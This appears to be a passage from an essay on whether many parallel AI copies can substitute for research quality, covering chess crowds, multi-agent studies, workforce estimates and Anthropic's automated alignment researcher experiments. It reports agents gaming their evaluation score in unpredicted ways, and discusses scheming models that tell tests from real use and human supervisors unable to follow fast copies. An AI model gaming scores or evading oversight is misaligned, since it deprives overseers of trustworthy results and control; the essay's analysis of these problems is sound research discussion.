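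A chess program with crude judgment can correct its errors and win by looking further ahead, because the rules give the exact result of every move and checkmate is unmistakable. But the gains from looking further ahead diminish. When a tester gave the program Stockfish 8 twice as much time on modern hardware, it gained only 14 points over 100 games, which is too few games to distinguish that from no gain. The computer scientists Guid and Bratko tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends partly on the quality of a program's evaluation function, the part that estimates how good a position is.

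The same tester estimated that Stockfish 8 on a home computer from 1997 would have played at a rating of about 3,000, a little above the supercomputer Deep Blue. He estimated that the better software was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

People depend even more on quick judgment. In blitz chess each player has about five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. An analysis of blitz tournaments found that results at that speed accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall skill. The better player's advantage therefore comes mostly from quick judgment, though slow thinking may still help any given player.

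Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World is the classic case of numbers against quality. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing their moves by vote. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he still won after 62 moves and four months.

Crowds have since done better, though not reliably. Andrew Paul recounts in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024, and that a year later twice as many held Magnus Carlsen to a draw. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, quotes Carlsen as saying that the World played "very, very sound chess" without choosing the most enterprising options. Voting would tend to produce that style, because it removes blunders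 more easily than it finds brilliant moves. These are single games, however, and the crowd that drew with Carlsen had expert advice as well as numbers. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) gives part of the credit to the team's mentor advisors.

### Teams of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of single AI agents and teams. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, either as one agent or as a team of up to four. In some teams the agents worked alone and a final step combined their answers. In others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

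The largest gain came on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded on 34.9% of the tasks and a team with a coordinator on 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. The work was easy to divide, because one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. On PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded on 56.8% of the tasks, the best teams on 34.6% (a relative loss of 39%) and the worst on 17.0% (a relative loss of 70%). To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and spent its budget on messages between agents.

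On average, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied so widely that the average is almost useless for predicting performance on a particular task. Kim and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their data fit this rule only loosely. Single agents did about equally well on financial analysis (34.9%) and command-line tasks (34.4%), yet using a coordinator nearly doubled the first score and cut the second by 19%. Whether a task can be divided seems to matter more than how hard it is.

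Their explanation is that one agent keeps everything it has learned in a single memory, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it. This recalls Vinge, who thought strongly superhuman minds would share thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. AI agents that send one another text still have the same limits as human colleagues in this respect.

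The fixed budget constrains teams more than a bootstrapping plan would. A developer that runs 10,000 copies pays for enough computing for all of them, so adding copies doesn't reduce each one's thinking time. The losses on PlanCraft therefore result partly from rationing. The gains on financial analysis are more informative, because the teams achieved them without spending more. Results from teams of four also provide little evidence about teams of thousands. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the cost per agent of building web applications was lowest at around eight agents and then rose, but this finding doesn't address the quality of the applications.

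### More attempts or longer thought

The simplest use of copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A problem that one attempt solves 10% of the time needs about 7 attempts for an even chance of success. At one in a thousand it needs about 700, and at one in a million about 700,000. Ten thousand copies making one attempt each would have about a 1% chance of solving that last problem, and no number of copies will solve a problem if every attempt has zero chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where each new problem often takes exponentially more computing power once repeated sampling has solved the easy ones.

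Someone also has to recognise the right answer. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produced a correct answer and how often it was then chosen. Five cheap models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, and 457 of the resulting 500 sets of three contained at least one correct program. The researchers got 453 correct answers by running the programs on the example cases printed with each problem and keeping the one that passed most. They got only 376 when they asked the same model to read its three programs and choose, mostly because it often failed to return a usable choice, and 437 once they fixed that fault. The mathematics problems had no examples to run, and there one model produced a correct answer to 38 of 60 problems but picked a wrong answer for eight of those 38.

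The study also priced numbers against quality directly. Its reference was Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, which got one attempt at each task. The best of the cheap models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, could make several attempts or plans, or review its own work:

| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra computation | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
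| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Work in phone and web apps (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Command line (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Opus 5.5 also reaches 99 in programming once a missing software library is supplied. In mathematics, extra attempts closed about half the gap, but at DeepSeek's peak prices they cost more per problem than using the better model. On the app tasks, they closed almost none of the gap. The comparison used only three candidates per problem, so it doesn't show what thousands would do. Thousands might not help on the app tasks, though, because an agent's actions there change the accounts it is working in, so it can't try everything and keep the best result.

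Serial thinking has mixed results too. When Flash stopped to review its own work every two steps on the app tasks, its score fell from 78 to 55. But *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that on graduate-level science questions, a model that refined its answer step by step beat a vote among parallel attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points for the same amount of computing. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested small models on mathematics and found that making them think longer could lower their accuracy, while parallel attempts kept it steady or raised it. The most likely explanation is that longer thought helps while there is a next step to work out, and does harm when a model that has finished starts to reconsider a correct answer. Reviewing work with the same judgment and no new information adds little.

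Some problems favour a single fast thinker however the work is arranged. Gwern's essay mentions a class of computations that computer scientists believe extra processors can't speed up much, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. It adds that quick approximate methods often exist for the important ones, so even here a clever shortcut can help more than speed.

### Alignment work of each kind

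Speed can replace better judgment when a task is a long chain of steps that an ordinary good researcher could take and check. For example, to trace how a small model arrives at a particular answer, a researcher switches off one part of the model, sees what changes, and uses the result to decide which part to test next. A cleverer person might guess the mechanism in a week. A researcher who would normally need six months would find it in about nine days at 20 times human speed, provided the experiments take seconds. Extra copies would add little to a single trace.

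Copies do better when attempts are separate and success is easy to recognise, as in the search for prompts that make a model give dangerous instructions. If one attempt in a thousand works, 10,000 copies making one attempt each will find about ten, and a reader can confirm each one in a minute. They will find fewer if they all think of similar prompts, as copies of one model tend to do. The developer can find these weaknesses without a brilliant attacker, though such an attacker might need far fewer attempts.

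Deciding what would count as evidence that a model is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate) belongs to neither group. Suppose the researcher wrongly assumes that the model can't tell a test from real use. A faster researcher will design more tests on that assumption, and 10,000 copies may all share it. The team also can't simply collect thousands of arguments for the model's safety and keep the best, because it has no equivalent of checkmate or example cases to show which arguments are right. If its judge of arguments is unreliable, a larger search is more likely to select one that is persuasive but wrong.

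## The slow company thought experiment

How much parallel copies could add to alignment research depends on how many a developer can run and how fast each one thinks. Estimates of both usually assume that the developer has just finished training a model and now runs it on the same chips.

### How many copies, and how fast

Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went through an example in 2023. He imagined a developer that trains a model for a year on a quarter of the computing power of all the AI chips then in the world. Those chips could do about 10^21 arithmetic operations a second, and the developer could put perhaps half of that to use. The model would have about 11 trillion parameters, and it takes roughly two operations per parameter to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The chips could therefore produce

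(0.5 × 10^21) / (2 × 11 × 10^12) ≈ 23 million tokens per second

or roughly 20 million. One copy can't write anything like that fast, because each token depends on the ones before it. Finnveden guessed 50 tokens a second, so 20 million tokens a second would mean 400,000 copies working side by side.

He also supposed that 100 tokens do as much for alignment research as one second of a human researcher's time. If a copy writes the 100 tokens one after another, it takes two seconds to do what a person does in one. The developer then has a gigantic institution of 400,000 researchers, each working at half human speed, which is equivalent to 200,000 people.

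Finnveden made a different assumption, however. He divided the 100 tokens into ten strands of ten, which ten copies write at the same time. Ten copies together then count as one researcher, who thinks five times faster than a person, and the developer has 40,000 of these researchers. The total is still 200,000. He also multiplied the speed by three, because chips run all day and people work about eight hours, which makes each researcher 15 times as fast as a human one. (He put the result at 15,000 researchers who each do 15 months of work per calendar month. He seems to have counted the longer working day in the speed but not in the total, and the consistent figure is about 40,000.)

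The same chips can therefore run a huge number of slow researchers or a tenth as many fast ones, depending on whether one copy or ten counts as a researcher. If it takes ten, no single copy does a researcher's job, so calling a copy "human-level" would be a mistake. Finnveden said that he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. If the true figure is 1,000, all the totals fall by a factor of ten.

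Finnveden concluded from numbers of this size that AI systems should overtake people at research while their average token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. The world has far fewer than 23 million AI researchers, so if each token were worth a full second, AI systems would already be doing much more research than people. The systems would make up for the lower quality by thinking for longer, dividing problems into small pieces and generating many solutions to choose from. Finnveden expected such systems to be easier to align than equally productive ones that make brilliant leaps, because a person could follow each small step.

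This applies the reassurance behind bootstrapping to single steps of thought instead of whole researchers. The reassurance is weaker if developers train the whole process on its final results, because the steps may then no longer mean what they appear to mean. Finnveden later wrote that OpenAI's o3 might have had enough of this training to contradict some of his hopes. He had also noted that someone who sees only the final answer might take the collective for a single very clever AI.

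Other estimates give faster copies. *How large of an army could you make*, an essay about the first human-level AI systems, puts the workforce in 2050 at around a million copies, each at 100 times human speed. It finds the years of work done per day from

work per day = X / (Y × Z)

where X is the computing power used in training, Y is what one copy needs for a year of work, and Z is the number of days the training took. A million copies at that speed would do about 270,000 years of work a day. The essay estimates that people at the time did about 547 years of AI capabilities research a day and 0.2 years of safety research. Its margin of error is enormous, with an 80% range that covers three to six orders of magnitude.

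The case for such high speeds rests partly on a comparison with typing. The essay calculates that Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, could write about 1,000 times faster than a person who types 40 words a minute. By the same standard, Finnveden's copy, which runs at 50 tokens a second, would be more than 50 times as fast as a human, yet it does research at half human speed. Both figures can be right because people do a lot of thinking that they never write down. A forecast of serial speed therefore depends at least as much on how many tokens correspond to one second of human thought as on how fast the chips are.

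*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts with a smaller population, perhaps 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, but projects rapid growth. More efficient models and more chips could multiply their number by about 25 each year if developers used all the gains to run more copies. There would then be 2.5 million after one year and more than 60 million after two, compared with about 10 million human researchers in all fields today.

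The 2025 thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed, a figure close to the one in the scenario *AI 2027*. If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.5, the estimates compare like this:

| Estimate | Researchers | Speed of each | Researcher-equivalents | Effective labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, one copy per researcher | 400,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 | about 320 |
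| Finnveden, ten copies per researcher | 40,000 | 5 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| *Slow corporations* | 200,000 | 50 | 10 million | about 22,000 |
| *How large of an army* | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 million | 100,000 |

The workforce in *Slow corporations* has half as many copies as Finnveden's half-speed workforce but about 70 times the effective labour. A report that a developer runs "hundreds of thousands of human-level researchers" would be true of either workforce.

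### Three companies

People find it hard to imagine what 200,000 fast researchers would achieve. The *Slow corporations* essay asks them to imagine losing researchers and time instead. It describes three companies with the same total computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
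| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | A normal mix, including some of the best | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips (a standard Nvidia AI chip) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. It gets 50 years because the AI copies think 50 times faster and so experience one calendar year as 50. It has few chips because each chip seems 50 times slower to the copies. Each company gets about 10 million chip-years in all.

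SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its star employees. The author guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. The author's best guess is about 20 times. These estimates cover only progress in algorithms, which is one part of what makes AI more capable.

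The thought experiment is aimed at people who think SlowCorp would be badly hampered but AutomatedCorp would gain little. They need to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where losing labour would hurt a lot but gaining it would hardly help. The argument compares us with imaginary aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are like our median ones. If these aliens ran the same thought experiment, they would see our NormalCorp much as we see AutomatedCorp. An alien who argued that extra speed could add little would be wrong, and we have no obvious evidence that our position is different.

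The size of the workforce matters surprisingly little here. SlowCorp has five times fewer people than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. The author chose these unequal steps to allow for crowding, and with the essay's exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 they add almost the same amount of labour:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Adding 196,000 researchers therefore multiplies effective labour by about three, and running them 50 times faster multiplies it by 50. Together they give a factor of about 160, not counting any gain from better staff.

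The guesses of 10 and 20 are much lower than 160 because progress also depends on computing power, and AutomatedCorp has no more of it than NormalCorp. If progress rises as a power of effective labour, a 10-fold speedup from 160 times the labour implies an exponent of about 0.45, so each doubling of labour speeds progress up by about 37%. A 20-fold speedup implies a gain of about 50% per doubling.

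The factor of 50 includes more than thinking speed. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of about three, so a copy thinks at most about 17 times as fast as a person at any given moment. That remaining factor of 17 also includes better coordination and the use of weaker models for easy jobs. The essay also assumes that developers have solved the problem of copies that all think alike. One commenter doubted this and expected 1,000 AI research groups to reach the same 20 insights 50 times over, but still accepted a tenfold speedup and thought a twentyfold one less likely.

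Crowding might also be milder among copies than among people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that about half of the apparent crowding in human research comes from a decline in average ability, since the most talented people become researchers first. A company that adds copies avoids this decline. But in a more pessimistic formula from the same paper, the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so a workforce ten million times larger makes progress only about 13 times faster.

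### Losing labour and gaining it

The argument works only if the two steps are comparable, and they may not be. People need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so they may achieve much more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week. The author suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate, but still expects the step from a week to a year to matter more than the step from a year to 50 years.

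A few excellent researchers may also matter more than the average. SlowCorp loses its best people, but AutomatedCorp gains no one better than NormalCorp's best, only many more people at that level. The essay could have corrected for this by making AutomatedCorp's researchers cleverer than any human, but it keeps every mind within the human range. It therefore describes a system that is human-level per instance, but at the very top of the human range, a higher standard than OpenAI's "roughly human-level".

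Another objection comes from economics. A farmer who loses 99% of a field's water will lose most of the wheat, but 100 times as much water will not grow much more. If AI companies already spend the right proportions on staff and chips, they might be at a similar balance point, where extra labour adds little. The author replies that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without such a balance point appearing. AI companies also can't hire staff who think 50 times faster at any price, so today's proportions reflect what they can hire as well as what would be most useful.

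The most serious complaint came from a commenter who noticed that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher. Nobody at a real company would know what to do with that many. SlowCorp could not finish a normal large training run, which takes longer than a week. Its staff would also use methods the industry developed for a very different ratio of people to chips.

The commenter concluded that SlowCorp fails for two reasons, a lack of labour and unsuitable methods, and that only the lack of labour turns into an advantage for AutomatedCorp. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world that had always had few researchers and plentiful chips. Its training runs might finish in a day, and it would have automated much more of its routine testing. It would still be slower than a real company, but the commenter had no idea by how much.

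This objection removes much of the support for the specific numbers. If readers can't picture the right SlowCorp, they can't use their intuitions about it to judge whether the speedup is 5 times or 50. But the objection doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would be slow. The wrong ratio of people to chips would hinder it less, because it has 50 subjective years to adapt its methods.

### A bet against Amdahl's law

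The scenario *AI 2027* assumes much larger speedups. Its multipliers are 5 for AI systems that can do all of an AI company's coding, 25 for systems that match its best researcher, 250 for systems vastly better than that researcher, and 2,000 for full superintelligence. By its median estimates, the last two steps would take about 19 and 95 years with human labour alone and no growth in computing power. The multipliers shorten the total to a few years.

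*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such multipliers are possible only if no task stays slow. Research at an AI company includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, as well as running experiments. The forecast's defence was that progress in one skill can compensate for slowness in another. For example, if researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments and AI doesn't speed that up at all, choosing much better experiments could still more than double the pace. The critic answered that skill in one activity can't make up for every bottleneck, and that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to limit progress at speedups as small as two times. AI will also probably be able to carry out experiments well before it has good judgment about which ones to run.

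In the discussion, the critic gave an example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no better than people at ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 100 times.

The example leaves out serial speed. Copies that are only as good as people at the ten activities can still do them 30 times faster if they think 30 times faster. The slow 1% then takes a thirtieth of the time, and the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100x to 3,000x. The limit in Amdahl's law comes from work that gets no faster, and a fast copy with ordinary human ability speeds up every task that consists only of thinking.

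Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the same point about mathematics in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. He expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, because the copies could do everything the mathematicians did. If the argument fails for AI research, AI research must need something other than thought, and the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments.

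The critic largely accepted this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. Part of the disagreement had been over the term "superhuman AI researcher". The critic had taken it to mean a system that was superhuman at the job of an AI researcher, while Greenblatt took it to mean one that beat people even at its weakest relevant skill. A system that meets Greenblatt's definition has no human-only tasks left to slow it down, but it is also likely to be far better than people at most things and may take longer to build. The critic withdrew the objection based on Amdahl's law but still doubted that a fixed supply of chips, data and human experts could support such large multipliers.

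### Waiting for the chips

Greenblatt's answer to the shortage of chips was that better researchers get more out of them. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company is about ten times better at using computing power than the median one. A system that exceeds the best employee by two more factors of ten would then be 100 times better than the best. This argument depends on the system being better than any human. AutomatedCorp's researchers are no better than the world's top 100, so they would get only the tenfold gain over the median employee, plus whatever they gain from having more time to plan each experiment.

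*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth spending millions of years of AI labour on designing them and analysing the results. But a commenter on the *Slow corporations* essay expected sharply diminishing returns from thinking longer about the next experiment, because researchers acquire good judgment mostly by running experiments and seeing what happens. A copy that thinks for 50 years but sees only one year's worth of results may not learn much more than a person does in a year.

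Some commenters thought that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those almost as large as the biggest training runs, rather than on total computing power. The supply of chips has grown enormously since 2012, but so has the size of the largest runs, so companies can't do many more near-frontier experiments than before. If this is right, the ten-million-fold growth in computing power is no evidence that extra labour would keep producing progress. Researchers have never seen what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and the number of these experiments stays the same.

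The author replied that AutomatedCorp could plan a final training run with about a thousandth of the computing power it might otherwise use, leaving enough for many experiments close to that size. It would give up the equivalent of a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might soon recover. The commenter agreed this was plausible, but asked whether anyone could have discovered RLHF or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. Models that small may not be capable enough for such methods to have any visible effect.

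Another commenter guessed that developers usually test new training methods within a factor of 100 of the final scale, because many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones or harm them. The author pointed out that a strong version of this view would make old discoveries useless for new models. But developers still use transformers, the design behind most language models since 2017, at scales far beyond those of the first experiments. Probably some discoveries carry over and others don't, and a company that can run few large experiments has trouble telling which is which.

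The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 knew these problems at first hand. In their scenario of 30 copies per employee at 30 times human speed, the company got extra chips to run the copies but none for experiments. At λ = 0.5, the 164-fold gain in effective labour is almost exactly the factor that separates AutomatedCorp from NormalCorp. The copies were no better than the employees they replaced, however. The researchers estimated how long a given amount of progress would take:

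| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 (1.5 times faster) | 30 years in 10 (3 times) |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 (about 3 times) | No estimate |
| 3 | No estimate | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 (10 times) | 10 years in 3 or 4 (about 3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 (3 times) | 10 years in 1 or 2 (5 to 10 times) |

Forethought summarised these estimates as a range of 2 to 20 times. Most were well below the 20 times in *Slow corporations*, and only Researcher 3's matched it. Researcher 4 expected the speedup to fade, while Researcher 5 expected it to grow. The sample was tiny, and the interviewers found the researchers through their own contacts.

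Much of the disagreement was about how wasteful today's research is. Researcher 3 thought better allocation of staff and chips alone could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 5 put the gain at 5%. One of the five said companies already use their chips very efficiently. Another thought large companies waste much of their effort because managers can't keep track of it, and that copies with the same weights might coordinate better. These disagreements among insiders suggest that an outsider's intuition about SlowCorp can't settle the matter. One researcher, who said a "software-only singularity just sounds terrifying", was glad that so many colleagues expected a bottleneck.

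A one-time speedup also differs from one that keeps growing. If each improvement in AI produced better AI researchers, who then produced a larger improvement, progress would accelerate without new chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of such acceleration at roughly even. For progress to stay rapid, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. The thought experiment doesn't establish whether this would happen, so AutomatedCorp could be 20 times faster than NormalCorp in its first month and then slow down as good ideas became harder to find.

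### Theory and experiments in alignment

All these estimates concern research on making AI more capable. The balance of thinking and waiting may be different in alignment research, and it certainly differs between branches of alignment research.

Theoretical work should benefit most from fast copies. A proof or a new definition often depends on a long chain of thought that a single person has to understand as a whole. Adding people helps little, and theoretical alignment research groups have stayed small. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in an online discussion that this makes AI labour different from extra staff. The researcher thought that human-level AI should be able to speed up theoretical work by 5 to 10 times, mainly because of its serial speed, and that a gain of more than 30 times was possible but much less certain.

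These figures are modest for copies that run 50 times faster than people. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 5 if about 18% of the work stays at human speed, and a speedup of 10 if about 8% does. People might easily need that much time to discuss results, check proofs and choose the next problem. An empirical project that spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments would go only about 1.6 times faster with the same copies.

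The other participant in that discussion agreed that a speedup of 5 to 10 times was plausible for theory but thought 30 times highly unlikely. If an AI makes a month of progress in a day, the people in charge can't absorb it in a day. They could let AI systems absorb it and choose the direction, but then they would no longer have the control that the safety case assumed. The participant expected large speedups mainly in work that is already fairly easy, such as patching one fault after another, and feared that such work would not lead to methods that still work for much more capable systems.

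The Redwood researcher answered that the target could be closer, because the first copies would only need to find out how to make human-level AI researchers trustworthy. Those researchers could then work on aligning something better. The first copies would also have the actual models to study, while today's researchers often have to guess what dangerous systems will be like. The other participant replied that the models can be studied only once a developer has trained them, and the training itself may be dangerous.

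Not all empirical alignment work is slow. One of Forethought's researchers said that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) uses a small share of a company's computing power, and that a shortage of talented people limits it more than a shortage of chips does. RLHF is a form of fine-tuning, and many other alignment experiments also adjust or test an existing model. Such work may therefore gain more from extra labour than research on new ways to train large models from scratch would.

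Choosing a model to experiment on is harder. One of Forethought's researchers suggested that RLHF might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, many fast copies with access only to small models could have missed the main alignment method of the early 2020s. Research on scheming faces the same difficulty. The copies can't find out whether a test for deception works by running it on a model too simple to deceive its developers, so they may have to wait for a larger model however fast they think.

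AutomatedCorp's human supervisors would be in roughly the position of SlowCorp. They would get a week for every year the copies live through, so they could not follow even a single copy in real time. At McAleese's rate of one hour of reading per 100 hours of work, a human staff of 4,000 could read about 4% of what the copies wrote, if the copies never duplicated one another's work.

Half-speed copies would be much easier to watch. One person can follow one of them and interrupt it before it gets far, although nobody can watch 400,000 at once. A cautious developer could slow its copies and run more of them, and might get more total thinking from the same chips, since slow copies use them more efficiently. AutomatedCorp could have 10 million researchers at human speed instead of 200,000 at 50 times that speed, but at λ = 0.5 this would cut its effective labour by a factor of about seven. The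 loss would be largest in theoretical work, where long chains of thought need speed and extra copies are least able to substitute for it.

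## Anthropic's parallel alignment researchers

Researchers at Anthropic tested Leike's idea of running many automated alignment researchers in parallel on a small scale in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem and left them to propose ideas, run experiments and share their results.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which uses two existing models to simulate people training an AI much smarter than they are. A weak model stands in for the people and labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

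Wen and colleagues used a teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with about 4 billion. In the main task, the models saw two chatbot replies and had to pick the one people preferred. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

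### Two researchers and nine agents

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace but could post findings to a shared forum and download the others' code.

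The agents started with working code for the published methods, which the researchers gave them. Anthropic describes the agents' work as "five further days" and plots their progress from the human score at hour zero. Measured from that score, the agents added 0.74. In the table, the two researchers are assumed to have worked eight hours a day, because the study gives only the number of days.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
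|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Labour | about 112 hours | 800 hours |
| PGR gained | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Gain per calendar day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gain per 100 hours of labour | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agents gained about 4.5 times as much per day as the researchers, but less than half as much per hour of labour. The hourly figure probably understates the agents' efficiency, because progress tends to get harder as the score approaches 1 and the researchers got part of their 0.23 from methods that other people had already invented. Still, Wen and colleagues' claim that the agents outperform human researchers is about what the agents produced as a team, using about seven times as much labour as the researchers.

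The two researchers who set the human baseline tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones, so nobody knows what people would have achieved if they had looked for new ideas too. The baseline also doesn't show what two people could do in 800 hours, or nine people in five days. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so their 0.97 is partly the result of choosing whatever happened to work on that test.

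### Better researchers or more research

The methods give some idea of how good each agent was. Wen and colleagues describe five, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, so the agents found several quite different ways to beat 0.23. Some came from directions the authors had expected to fail.

Most of the methods look like ideas a person could have had. One trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then on all of them in smaller steps. This alone scored 0.68. Wen and colleagues call most of the ideas intuitive and simple, though a few struck them as alien. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the methods than they would have needed to invent them, which supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it, at least for ideas of this kind.

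So the experiment looks more like a lot of competent research than unusually good research. The authors come close to this view when they discuss "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. They write that if results are all that matter, it's debatable whether agents need taste or only diversity. An elegant idea may do worse than a crude one, and an agent that tries both will find out. Because every attempt gets a score, an agent with poor taste wastes some computing power but doesn't end up believing in the wrong method.

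A cleaner test would compare the nine agents with one agent working alone for 800 hours, or with people who had the same freedom and number of hours. The result shows that nine agents were enough, but without such a comparison it can't show how much the ninth agent added or give a value for the parallelization exponent.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Divided evenly among a thousand agents, 800 hours of work would take 48 minutes. But a single training run on these small models can take nearly two hours, so every agent would have to start its experiment before any results were available. Each of the nine agents had about 89 hours, enough to do more than 40 such runs in sequence and learn from every failure.

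### Copies that converge

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment with two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team started with its own broad research direction, while those in the other team got none. To see how varied the work was, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models.

The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of methods. Many of them chose self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with assigned directions continued to try a wider range of methods, and their team improved faster and finished with a higher score.

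This is direct evidence that N copies are not automatically worth N researchers, and it supports Trammell's worry about how similar today's copies are. If the exponent is 0.5, nine agents are worth only three. The result also suggests that the exponent depends on both the model and how people organise the copies. But it comes from only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

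In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the agents began. This pool also leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed, and agents that had committed to them wasted time. Broad directions worked better because each agent could adjust its plan as results came in.

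### From small models to production

To test whether the agents' methods worked beyond the original dataset, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to new tasks in mathematics and programming, with some changes to the settings. The best method improved results on both. The other worked in mathematics but failed in programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

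The hardest test used Anthropic's production systems and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 that estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, corrects the labels, and trains the student again. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the large model's own opinions badly, since they only had it choose between A and B without reasoning first. That may be right, but so far the agents have succeeded only on small models. The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted, which is another reason to test their methods on fresh data.

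### Ten known failures

In the August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour for which public tests already exist. These misbehaviours include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each misbehaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy would propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour, see the score and try again.

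The score is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result closed by training. Each failure has three to five tests, and the researchers combine the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that makes no progress on any one test scores zero overall.

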